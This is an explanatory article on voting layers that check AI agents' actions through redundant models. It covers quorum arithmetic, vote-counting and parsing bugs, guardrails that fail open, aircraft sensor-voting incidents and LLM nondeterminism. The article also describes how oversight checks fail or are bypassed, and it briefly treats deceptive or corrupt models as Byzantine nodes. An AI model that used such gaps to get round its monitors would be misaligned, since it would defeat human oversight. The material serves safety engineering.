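# How safety voting among redundant AI models can itself fail: vote-counting bugs, loss of synchronisation and deadlock

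## What is a safety voting layer, and what new ways to fail does it bring?

A safety voting layer is software that puts the same question to several AI models and lets a system act only when enough of the answers match. The idea comes from spacecraft computers and replicated databases, whose designers have long run several units side by side so that the group can carry on when one of them fails. The voting layer adds new software between the models' answers and the system's actions, and that software can fail even when every model works properly.

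*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an AI agent that must keep a database's disks less than 80% full. When a backup volume reaches 95%, the agent finds a directory called "active", misunderstands the name, and prepares a command to delete everything in it. The directory holds the database's only active restore points. Ordinary access controls let the command through because the agent has permission to run it and the syntax is correct.

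Now suppose a voting layer with four models stands between this agent and the database. The layer sends each model the proposed command, the disk readings and the agent's reasons. Each model independently returns "approve" or "reject", and the layer counts the votes. A decision requires three matching votes. Three models reject and one approves, so the layer blocks the command. If three models had approved, the layer would have passed the command on, and the command would have deleted the backups.

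Each of the four models is a replica, one of several models, or copies of one model, that answer the same question in parallel. The voting layer is everything between the replicas and the action, and the voter is the part of it that compares and counts the votes. The quorum is the number of matching votes the system needs before it acts, which here is three. Many systems use a simple majority as their quorum, as in a two-out-of-three vote. A majority of four replicas is also three, but in larger groups the quorum can be larger than a majority. The rule in the next few paragraphs requires five votes from seven replicas, where a majority would be four.

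### Why four replicas and not three

The number of replicas a vote needs depends on how badly one of them can fail. A replica that crashes only stops sending messages. A Byzantine fault is worse because the replica behaves arbitrarily. It may send "approve" to one recipient and "reject" to another, which engineers call equivocation. The term "Byzantine" goes back to a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must coordinate an attack by messenger while some of them are traitors.

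A group with such members has to preserve two properties. Agreement means that no two correct replicas commit to different decisions, and liveness means that the group eventually reaches a decision. (Texts on distributed systems call agreement "safety", which could be confusing in a discussion of harm.) To preserve both with f Byzantine replicas, a group needs at least N = 3f + 1 members.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Byzantine Coordinator Voting* gives a counting argument for why a group needs at least 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones. The group must be able to decide on N − f votes, because the f faulty replicas may never send theirs. But the missing votes may instead belong to correct replicas with slow connections, which leaves all f faulty replicas among those that answered. For the correct votes to outnumber the faulty ones in that case, (N − f) − f must be greater than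 f. That gives N > 3f, so N must be at least 3f + 1.

With f = 1, the rule gives four replicas and a quorum of 2f + 1 = 3. Any two groups of three share at least two replicas. At most one replica is faulty, so at least one correct replica belongs to both groups. A correct replica votes only once per decision, so "approve" and "reject" cannot both get three votes.

Three replicas fail this test. If the replicas are A, B and C, and C is faulty, the quorum can be no higher than two, since C may stay silent. On a hard case, A may vote to approve the deletion and B to reject it, even though both are sound. C sends "approve" to A and "reject" to B. A counts two approvals and B counts two rejections, so both have a quorum, and the two correct replicas commit to opposite decisions.

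### One counter or many, one model or several

That failure requires A and B to do their own counting. If all three replicas sent their votes to one central voter, C could cast only one vote and would gain nothing by equivocating. With a trustworthy central voter, 2f + 1 replicas are enough, because any f + 1 matching votes include at least one from a correct replica. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) arrives at the same smaller number by treating model errors as crash faults, meaning incorrect but not adversarial. That label is loose, because a crashed replica returns nothing, whereas a mistaken model returns a vote that counts. The smaller number seems to depend mainly on having a single counter.

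The replicas cannot outvote the voter if it makes a mistake. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about existing systems that pool the answers of several language models. They normally assume a trusted coordinator or well-behaved participants, so none of them is a consensus protocol in the fault-tolerance sense. Sometimes the coordinator is itself a model. In *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025), three different models answer the same prompt in isolation, and a fourth language model reads their answers and writes the final one as "sole decision authority". Unlike the first three, the fourth model has no replicas to guard against its mistakes.

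The alternative is to let the replicas vote by exchanging messages. The best-known method is Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, or PBFT, which Castro and Liskov published in 1999. One replica acts as leader and sends a proposal to the others. All replicas then report to one another which proposal they received, and a replica that has 2f + 1 matching reports announces that it is ready to commit. It acts once it has 2f + 1 such announcements. If the leader is faulty or stalls, the group replaces it and tries again. PBFT removes the single counter, but the number of messages grows with the square of the number of replicas. The code also has to handle timeouts, signatures and changes of leader, and programmers can make mistakes in any of these.

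A designer also chooses what to replicate. Copies of one model are easy to run, and their answers are comparatively easy to compare. But an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest, which is called a common-mode failure. He and Yu assume that errors in models from the same family are highly correlated, up to the limit of 1.0, unless they have better evidence. At a correlation of 1.0, four votes provide no more information than one. Different models from different developers should share fewer errors, though nobody has a reliable way to prove that two models fail independently. Such models also differ in speed and in how they word and format their answers, which makes it harder for the voter to determine whether two answers are the same.

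### The proposal by deVadoss and Artzt

The most direct statement of the idea as a safety measure is deVadoss and Artzt's *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025). They argue that other methods are weak because attackers get around the refusals that developers train into models, and because formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system behaves correctly, does not scale to large models. They conclude that designers should expect any single model to fail, treat a corrupt or deceptive model as a Byzantine node, and build the system so that the other models contain it.

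The proposed architecture has 3f + 1 isolated modules that all receive the same input. A module can affect the outcome only through its vote. The consensus layer may be a central voter or a message protocol such as PBFT. The paper advises using a protocol where the stakes are high, because it catches equivocation. Since free-form answers are hard to compare, the paper suggests reducing outputs to a small set of commands or labels before the count. For continuous tasks, it proposes lockstep, in which every module processes one frame of input and waits for the group to agree before starting the next. A supervisor restarts modules that the others outvote too often. A restarted module with a memory or a plan in progress must get the current state from its peers before it resumes.

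The proposed voting layer has three intended uses. In a self-driving car, several perception and planning modules would vote on whether to brake, continue or swerve. Several instances of an AI assistant would answer the same question, and the system would distrust any instance whose answer contained material the others had avoided. A swarm of drones would agree on a formation or a target even if a few of its members were faulty. The proposal cites flight control as a precedent, in particular the Space Shuttle's four synchronised computers with an independently programmed fifth as backup.

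In the car example, four of five modules classify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag, the fifth takes it for a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. In the paper, the fifth module is wrong, but the result of the vote would be the same if it were right. The paper acknowledges this problem when it discusses thresholds. A rule that needs three of five modules to flag a hazard will miss a hazard that only one specialised module can detect, while a rule that reacts to any single alarm lets one faulty module stop the car. The vote therefore protects against a lone faulty module only for the type of error the designer has chosen to guard against. For five modules and one fault, the paper also allows action on either three or four votes, but three is too few for the overlap guarantee.

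The paper acknowledges that tolerating one fault takes four times the computation and that each round of voting adds delay. It also acknowledges that the consensus layer can itself introduce new risks, including "bugs in the voting logic, or synchronization issues". It describes keeping replicas synchronised and handling disagreement between them as "essentially new failure modes that need testing".

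The passage is short and does not cover how such bugs would arise or how often. The paper is a design argument, with no working voter, fault injection (deliberately causing faults to see how a system responds) or measured failure rate. It gives good reasons to think that voting can contain the effects of one bad model. But it relies on analogy with aerospace and databases, where the replicas were deterministic programs, to address whether the added machinery causes fewer failures than it prevents.

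### Systems that already count model votes

He and Yu went further than a design and built a prototype in which a panel of models with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, must approve a change to cloud infrastructure before it runs. They tested it on 500 scenarios of their own. A single model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%, with a median delay of between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds. This large improvement is the best evidence here that voting can be worthwhile. However, the figures exclude scenarios that He and Yu classed as ambiguous, where a panel is presumably most likely to split. The panel also uses weighted votes and gives some roles a veto, so the result does not carry over directly to simpler voting systems.

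A financial application is closer to production. Chainlink's *Establishing a Unified Standard for Asset Servicing* describes a project with 24 financial institutions, including Swift and Euroclear, in which several language models read the same company announcement, such as a share split, and extract its terms. Software compares the results field by field, using adjustable supermajority thresholds. An institution then checks and signs the record before it goes out to the market. Chainlink reports that the models reached consensus on every event it analysed. It also reports 100% accuracy, but credits that to the institutions that checked and completed the records, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate the vote is on its own.

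GenLayer, a blockchain project, has gone furthest towards removing the central vote counter. Its validators, the computers that check transactions, run different AI models. One validator, the leader, proposes a result. The others work independently and submit encrypted votes, and a majority is enough to accept the result. If no consensus forms, the system may mark the transaction "Undetermined" or hand it to a new leader. GenLayer was still on test networks as of March 2026, according to Stakely's *GenLayer launches Bradbury, its new testnet for testing AI within blockchain consensus* (2026). Off-the-shelf components are also appearing. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) lists majority voting across models as a defence against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory.

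### Five classes of failure

Such a layer has five classes of failure. The following table gives a hypothetical example of each, using the command that would delete the backups.

| Class | What goes wrong | In the backup example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | The voter counts wrongly or applies the wrong quorum | One replica sends its approval twice after a network error, and two approvals pass as three |
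| False mismatch | The voter treats equivalent answers as different | Three replicas reject the command in different words, and the voter finds no two answers alike |
| Desynchronisation | Correct replicas work from different inputs, times, memories or software versions | Two replicas see the current directory listing and two see yesterday's |
| No decision | No answer reaches the quorum, or the group waits forever | Two replicas approve and two reject |
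| Approval of a wrong answer | Every part of the layer works, and the quorum backs a mistake | Three replicas misunderstand the word "active" just as the agent did |

The table sorts failures by where they begin, which is often not where an operator notices them. Replicas that have fallen out of step look to the voter like replicas that disagree, and the operator may see a group that cannot decide. A supervisor of the kind that deVadoss and Artzt propose could then restart a sound replica that disagreed with the others because it alone had the current data.

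Miscounting is the most direct threat to the agreement property, because it lets the system act on a decision the votes didn't support. Failing to reach a decision is a loss of liveness, and how much that matters depends on the task. If a vote on deleting data from a database stalls, the disk stays full for another hour, so that voting layer can be fail-safe (able to stop in a harmless state). A car at speed has no harmless state to stop in, so its voting layer has to be fail-operational (able to keep working through a fault). Language models may make deadlock more likely than it was in older systems. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) points out that the classical guarantees cover deterministic algorithms, and that it is unclear how far they apply to models whose output varies from run to run.

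Approving a wrong answer violates neither property, because the replicas still agree and decide on time. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) separates this case from Byzantine faults because the validators follow the protocol and do not equivocate, yet endorse the same invalid result. One mistaken validator does no harm if the others reject or abstain, but a wrong result can pass when enough validators make the same mistake to fill a quorum. A stricter consensus protocol would not help. He and Yu observe that, given the command to delete the backups, classical consensus would carry it out on every node.

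## What can go wrong in the code that counts the votes?

Counting four votes takes only a few lines of code, and most bugs are in the steps around the count. In the backup example, the voter has to receive each replica's answer, authenticate it (check which replica sent it), parse it (turn the text into "approve" or "reject"), add it to the count, compare the total with the quorum of three, and release or block the command. A mistake at any of these steps can release a command that fewer than three replicas approved.

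Voting on sensor readings proved harder than the Space Shuttle's designers expected. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, they planned to compare redundant readings, discard any that differed too much from the others, and use the middle value if three good ones remained, but "virtually nothing proved to be simple". The readings had to come from the same moment, and the code had to work with four, three, two or even one of them. The limit for discarding a reading had to be tight enough to catch faults but loose enough to avoid false alarms.

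### From arrival to count

The typical bug at the receiving step appears when replicas are slow to respond. Suppose the code requires at least 75% approval and divides the approvals by the number of votes it has received. If two of the four replicas time out and the other two approve, the code calculates two out of two, or 100%, and releases the command. If three time out, one approval is enough. The code has to divide by the number of replicas in the group, whether or not they answered. This bug may do the most damage on hard cases, because a reasoning model probably takes longer to assess a confusing command.

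A vote can also arrive twice, because a replica that gets no confirmation sends it again. Code that adds one for every message then counts both copies. Storing each vote under its replica's identity prevents this. A stale vote, left over from an earlier round, is harder to notice because it is genuine. For example, a replica might approve a command to delete snapshots older than 90 days. If the agent then changes the command to delete everything, the late approval could arrive during the second vote and be counted. Each vote therefore needs to carry a fingerprint of the exact command it was cast on. The system should then execute the command with that fingerprint, not a version the agent writes out again afterwards.

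Authentication fails if the vote-counting code takes the sender's name from the text of the message, since one replica could then vote in another's name. A digital signature prevents this only if it covers the name, the command and the particular decision. *Agora* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search four consensus implementations and found 15 new logic bugs, two of which involved signatures or the binding of messages to their contents. It also describes a simpler mistake in code for EPaxos, a protocol for replicated databases, where a function fills in one message but sends a different one, which may contain outdated data.

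A parser that looks for the word "reject" and treats everything else as approval will count an empty answer or an error page as a vote for the proposed action, such as deleting the backups. Counting unreadable answers as rejections is safer, but it makes a broken replica look the same as a working one that voted to reject. A third value, "no valid vote", avoids both problems as long as it counts towards neither the approval quorum nor the rejection quorum.

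Ties cause trouble when code picks the most common answer without checking for a quorum. Python's standard counting tool lists equally common answers in the order they first appeared, so the fastest replica's answer wins a 2–2 split. Another common shortcut searches a set of text answers for the one with the most votes. Python can order such a set differently each time the program starts, so the same four votes may release the command on one run and block it on the next. Requiring three matching votes prevents both problems, but the designer then has to decide what the system does when no answer gets three.

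### How large the quorum must be

Suppose five replicas, A to E, exchange messages to vote on a deletion, and E is faulty. The quorum is three, a simple majority. A and B vote to approve, while C and D vote to reject. E sends "approve" to A and B, and "reject" to C and D. A and B each count three approvals (from A, B and E), while C and D each count three rejections (from C, D and E). Both sides have a quorum, so correct replicas commit to opposite decisions.

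The only replica in both groups is E. Two groups of q replicas have 2q places between them, but there are only N replicas to fill those places, so at least 2q − N replicas must belong to both groups. The overlap is certain to include a correct replica only if it is larger than f, the number of faulty ones:

2q − N > f, and therefore q > (N + f)/2

With N = 5 and f = 1, the quorum q must be 4. It has to be greater than 3, and it can't be higher than 4 because E might not vote, which would leave only N − f = 4 votes.

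The formula 2f + 1 gives the right quorum for groups of exactly 3f + 1 members. The table shows what happens when a designer applies it to groups of other sizes.

| Replicas (N) | Faults tolerated (f) | 2f + 1 | Smallest safe quorum | Votes left if faulty replicas stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

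deVadoss and Artzt allow a threshold of "3 (or 4)" sign-offs from five modules. Three is enough if a trustworthy central voter counts them, but the message protocol they advise for high-stakes uses needs four.

Adding a fifth replica to a group of four therefore weakens it if the quorum in the configuration file stays at three. A wrong comparison operator can cause the same error. The code should require more than (N + f)/2 votes. For five replicas this value is exactly 3, so code that tests for "at least" accepts three votes when it should require four. For four replicas the value is 2.5, so both versions require three votes and tests on a group of four would not reveal the bug.

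### Voting field by field

A voter may count each part of a multi-part answer separately, which can produce a result that no replica proposed. Suppose a database has three backups, and three replicas each propose which ones to delete to make room. Each replica proposes keeping one backup and deleting the other two, but each keeps a different one. Every backup then has two votes out of three for deletion, so a majority voter deletes all three.

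| | Backup 1 | Backup 2 | Backup 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Replica B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Replica C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority in each column | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For each of the three backups, two of the three replicas vote to delete it, so the system deletes them all. No replica proposed deleting all three (1,1,1), and a replica that is required to keep one backup would reject that result. Yet no replica is faulty, and the voter counts correctly. Social choice theorists call this kind of result a discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on separate questions produce an inconsistent set of answers.

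A higher threshold doesn't necessarily help. If four replicas each vote to keep a different one of four backups and delete the other three, every deletion gets three of the four votes, so a three-vote threshold would still delete all the backups. Only unanimity on every field guarantees that the result is something a replica proposed.

The voter could compare whole answers instead. In the example it would find three different proposals and no quorum, which protects the backups but leaves the disk full. Whole answers also match less often, since a trivial difference in one field prevents a match. The voter could also combine the fields and then check the result, either against a fixed rule such as "at least one backup must remain" or by sending it back to the replicas for a second vote. In Chainlink's project the participating institutions check the combined record, but a system that acts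 without human review needs an automatic check. Counting the fields separately is harmless if they place no constraints on one another.

### Errors that become approvals

The final step releases or blocks the command. Engineers say a check fails open if it breaks and the command goes ahead anyway, and fails closed if it breaks and the command is blocked.

There seems to be no published case of a panel of AI models miscounting votes in service. The available evidence concerns guardrails, which are filters that screen what goes into or comes out of a single model. It is relevant because a designer could use such a guardrail as one replica in a panel.

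LiteLLM, which routes requests to many AI models, has a guardrail that uses a judge model to score a request or response from 0 to 100. According to LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the guardrail blocks content only if it gets a readable score below the threshold. If the judge can't be reached or its verdict is unreadable, the software logs a warning and lets the content through. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library describes a similar default, under which a check that fails to run reports no violation and the request continues. An optional stricter mode raises an error instead. Mend's *Error handling* describes the same default, along with a separate marker for failed execution that helps only if the application checks it.

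OpenAI and Mend both call this default "fail-safe", which is almost the opposite of what the term means in safety engineering, so an engineer from that field could easily leave the wrong mode on. These defaults are documented choices, not bugs. They are reasonable where a guardrail only checks for politeness and an outage would otherwise take down the whole product, but they are a poor choice for a command that deletes backups.

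NVIDIA's guardrail library, by contrast, tends to treat a missing or unreadable verdict as unsafe. Some guard models reason at length before giving a verdict, and NVIDIA's *Content Safety* warns that this reasoning can use up the model's whole output allowance and leave the verdict empty. The parser typically treats an empty verdict as unsafe, and another NVIDIA parser returns "harmful" if it can't read the answer. As a result, formatting errors can block harmless content. In *CrewAI Guardrails output issue*, a user of an agent-building tool reports that its parser rejected a verdict marked "valid: true" because extra characters followed it.

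In a panel, these defaults can produce several false votes at once. Suppose all four replicas in the backup example depend on the same provider, and its service goes down. If they fail open, the voter receives four approvals and releases the command, although no model has read it. If they fail closed, it receives four rejections, and the disk stays full until the service returns.

Operators can also be wrong about whether their system fails open, letting requests through, or fails closed, blocking them. Fiddler, a company whose guardrails plug into LiteLLM, has separate settings for two kinds of failure. By default, a request is blocked if the Fiddler service is unreachable but goes through if one of the service's internal checks times out. Fiddler also warns that older versions of LiteLLM accept a setting called "fail_on_error" but silently ignore it. Acteon, a smaller project, used to fail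 open by default but now fails closed. It counts errors separately from approvals and denials, so an operator can see when checks have stopped working.

The clearest bugs on record involve checks that never ran. In March 2026 a contributor to LiteLLM (2026) submitted a fix for guardrails attached to a particular model, which ran on streamed responses but silently failed to run on responses that arrived in one piece. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026) describes a script that scans code before a developer saves it to the project's history. In some sessions the computer used a Python installation that lacked a component the scanner needed. The scanner crashed, the surrounding script hid the error, and the version-control program received a success signal. Tests that use only harmless code would miss this bug, because a working scanner would also approve that code.

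### One bad certificate in HotStuff

A misplaced check can also let one faulty replica stop the whole group. Liu and colleagues document such a bug in an open-source implementation of HotStuff, a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol that some blockchains use. A maintainer had already confirmed the bug on the project's issue tracker, and it is not one of the 15 that Liu and colleagues discovered.

HotStuff proceeds in numbered rounds. When a quorum approves a proposal, the protocol bundles the signed votes into a certificate as proof. If a round times out, each replica sends the leader the most recent certificate it holds. The leader combines these into an aggregate and attaches it to the next proposal.

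The code had two errors. The leader put certificates into the aggregate without verifying them, and the other replicas verified only the one with the highest round number. A faulty replica could therefore send a forged certificate with a very high round number, and the correct replicas would check only that one. They would find it invalid and reject the entire proposal, including the valid certificates. The faulty replica could do this in every round.

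This bug doesn't break agreement, because no correct replica accepts the forgery. But it does break liveness: a single faulty replica can stop the group from making progress, even though the protocol should tolerate one. The leader can prevent this by verifying each certificate before including it. A panel of AI models would have a similar weakness if its voter parsed all the answers in one operation and abandoned the count at the first error, because one malformed answer would then block the result.

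### A failed sensor that came back

Two aircraft investigations show how a voting layer can fail when selecting which members' outputs to use. Both aircraft had redundant sensors and software to exclude faulty ones, though neither used AI in its flight controls.

On 1 August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth when its displays warned that it was flying too fast and too slowly at the same time. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilots switched off the autopilot and returned to Perth by hand. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the cause to the unit that measures acceleration, which had six accelerometers for redundancy. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) gives the sequence:

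1. In June 2001 accelerometer 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but this one could still produce high false values. The software excluded it and recorded the fault.
2. The unit restarted whenever the aircraft's electrical system did. The record of the fault survived in a maintenance computer, but the start-up code did not read it.
3. In August 2005 accelerometer 6 failed. The software correctly excluded it, but let accelerometer 5 back into the calculation for the flight controls.
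4. The false values reached the autopilot and the primary flight computer about a second later.

The bug had been in the software from the beginning. Other functions in one early version happened to suppress it, but a 1998 revision meant to make repairs easier exposed it again. Certification tests never covered the sequence of one accelerometer failing with high readings, a restart, and then a second accelerometer failing. The manufacturer knew of four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, but none had reported false outputs.

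As a further defence, the primary flight computer compared the readings with those of an independent backup unit and chose the middle value. Analysis during development had indicated that the errors this function guarded against couldn't occur, but Boeing kept it, and it made the upset less severe.

Redundancy also explains why the broken accelerometer was still on board after four years. One failure left enough working parts, so the rules did not require a repair. Boeing, quoted by the ATSB, said operators decided on economic grounds whether to replace such a unit. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* uses the incident as its example of failure masking, where a system tolerates a fault so well that nobody notices it. The US aviation regulator ordered airlines back to the early version within a month. Tests of the corrected version included failing several components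 and then restarting the unit.

The supervisor that deVadoss and Artzt propose for AI modules could repeat the 777's mistake if it kept its list of distrusted modules only in temporary memory.

The Space Shuttle had a related problem with its rotation sensors. In orbit the correct reading was usually close to zero, so a sensor stuck at zero appeared to be working, and NASA found that even four-way redundancy could not reveal the fault. If two sensors stuck unnoticed, the software might later exclude the two that still worked. An AI replica that approves everything would be equally hard to spot as long as the agent proposed only harmless commands.

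### Two spikes and a gap in the filter

Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when it suddenly pitched down, then did so again less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 seriously. The ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) found that one of the aircraft's three air data units had been sending brief false values, or spikes. Some of the spikes were in the readings for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A high angle can lead to a stall, so the flight computers respond by lowering the nose.

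For most measurements the computers used the median of the three units' values, which a single bad value can't move far. Angle of attack was an exception because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1 on the left. A test flight in 1991 had shown a similar problem, and Airbus redesigned the filter. The new version worked as follows:

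1. The computer compared the three values with their median 25 times a second.
2. It normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either strayed too far from the median, the computer held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If any sensor kept straying for more than a second, the computer rejected that source for the rest of the flight.
4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computer took the current average of sensors 1 and 2. For that one sample it neither compared the values with the median nor limited how fast the result could change.

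The first spike on sensor 1 started the 1.2-second hold but lasted less than a second, so the computer did not reject the source. A second spike was present when the hold ended, and the computer accepted it without a check. Airbus's simulation of the first pitch-down used 50.6 degrees for sensor 1 and 2.3 degrees for sensor 2, which average about 26. The computer reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on pitch.

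Airbus left the sample unchecked because it judged 1.2 seconds to be the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. The computer therefore had to take a fresh value before it could start another hold, but nothing in the design ensured that this value was sound.

The aircraft had three primary flight computers, but having several vote counters could not help because they all used the same faulty algorithm. The first computer detected a mismatch between its two internal channels and gave up control, and a different computer was in charge when the second pitch-down came.

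Airbus's safety assessment had found only one way that false angles could push the nose down, which was for two units to fail at the same time. It estimated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus had also considered spikes from a single unit but concluded that the filter could handle them. The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours, so routine flying was unlikely to expose the gap. According to the ATSB's *Safety issue* record, the revised algorithm dropped the 1.2-second hold, and the airline's A330 fleet had an interim version by November 2009.

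### Faults inside the voter itself

In all these cases the computer correctly followed faulty instructions, but the hardware that counts the votes can also break. Balasubramanian and Prasad (2016) point out in *A Fault Tolerance Improved Majority Voter for TMR System Architectures* that standard calculations for triple redundancy assume it never does. They examined the classical circuit for a two-out-of-three vote, in which three gates each check whether a different pair of inputs are both 1, and a fourth gate outputs 1 if any of them finds such a pair.

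In the paper's list of possible internal faults, the circuit still gives the right answer in 42.86% of cases. This percentage doesn't measure the circuit's reliability, because the list gives rare multiple faults the same weight as single ones. For each of the eight possible inputs, the three inner gates can be wrong in seven ways, which makes 56 cases. When the majority is 1, the output is still correct in 24 of the 28 cases. When the majority is 0, it is wrong in all 28, because a single false 1 from any inner gate is enough to change the result.

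The direction of the error therefore depends on what 1 stands for. If 1 means "approve", any fault in these gates turns a majority for rejection into an approval. If it means "reject", the same faults block commands that most replicas approved, and far fewer of them let a bad command through. A software voter can get a similar bias towards caution by starting every decision at "block" and changing it only after finding a full quorum of valid approvals.

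## Why do sound replicas give different answers, and how does the voter compare them?

A voter with no bugs can still fail to find a quorum because its replicas, all working properly, give different answers. Different models usually word their answers differently, and copies of one model can also disagree on the same prompt, even with random sampling switched off.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token. With sampling on, the software picks the next token at random but favours high scores. With sampling off, it always picks the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. Even with greedy decoding, most servers don't always produce the same answer to the same prompt.

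### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Computers round the result of every addition to a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the total. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use. The next number above 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first, the result rounds back to 1.0, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027.

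Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, shows that answers differ mostly because the number of requests a server is handling affects the order in which it adds numbers. Servers process requests from many users together in a batch. The programs that run on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, are called kernels, and they divide up their sums according to the size of the batch. A common explanation is that the GPU's many processors may finish their parts of a sum in a different order each time. This is mostly wrong, since a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gives identical results down to the last bit.

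*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, the GPU splits the sum to keep two processors busy. One computes a + b, the other c + d, and the GPU adds the two results. If three more requests join the batch, there is enough work for each processor to handle whole sums, so a single processor adds a, b, c and d in sequence.

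The resulting difference is tiny, and it changes the answer only if two tokens have nearly equal scores. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead, and the two runs then continued from different texts.

Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with sampling off. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are right, since Queens is part of the city. But if a voter compared whole texts, two of these answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

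In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, ran them again on a busy server, and compared 512 tokens of each answer. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first difference, most pairs of answers differed again almost at once. The counting method may partly explain this, since one extra word shifts every later token out of position.

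The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviations of each model's results across the set-ups on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (percentage points) | Accuracy in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format | Accuracy in 32-bit format | Answer length in BF16 (tokens) |
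|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

With 30 problems, a single changed answer moves the accuracy by 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is just under three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same DeepSeek model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, presumably because gains and losses cancel out. A voter has to act on one answer at a time, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.

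None of these experiments measured how often a vote of "approve" or "reject" changes. A replica that returns a single word should change its vote only when the two options are almost tied. A replica that reasons first is more likely to change its vote, because an early change of wording can lead to a different argument. If so, copies of one model will split most often on difficult commands, where a split is at least informative to the operator.

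### Making the copies agree to the last bit

Thinking Machines removed the variation by rewriting the kernels to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels are slower because they can no longer divide up each sum in whichever way is fastest. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds using the standard software.

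The slowdown also affects other users of the same server. Gond and colleagues measured a total throughput of 845 tokens per second with ten ordinary requests and 931 with eleven. When one of the eleven required a reproducible answer, the server switched all of them to the slower kernels and the total fell to 415. A replica that shares a server with ordinary traffic would slow that traffic each time it voted.

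Their alternative, LLM-42, keeps the fast kernels and checks the output afterwards. The server generates a few dozen tokens normally, then recalculates them in a batch of fixed size, where the order of additions is always the same. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the recalculated token at that point, discards the rest and continues. It releases tokens to the user only after this check. Requests that don't need reproducible answers skip the check, so in the test with eleven requests the server still produced 911 tokens per second.

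CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, reads each prompt separately, then generates all answers in a batch fixed at 256, filling empty places with dummy requests. This works well on a busy server but wastes most of the computation on a quiet one. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places. A panel that votes only occasionally, on its own servers, would be close to that worst case. The direct test of reproducibility was small, with 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer, although the paper also includes a proof.

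These methods all assume that the replicas run on the same type of GPU. Different types use different kernels, and the circuits that multiply matrices round differently from one generation to the next. Yuan and colleagues proposed a remedy called LayerCast, which stores a model's weights (its learned numbers) in 16 bits but does all the arithmetic in 32. This makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token, but it doesn't eliminate them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven matrix multiplications with LayerCast's method on three types of GPU, and none of the seven gave identical bits on all three.

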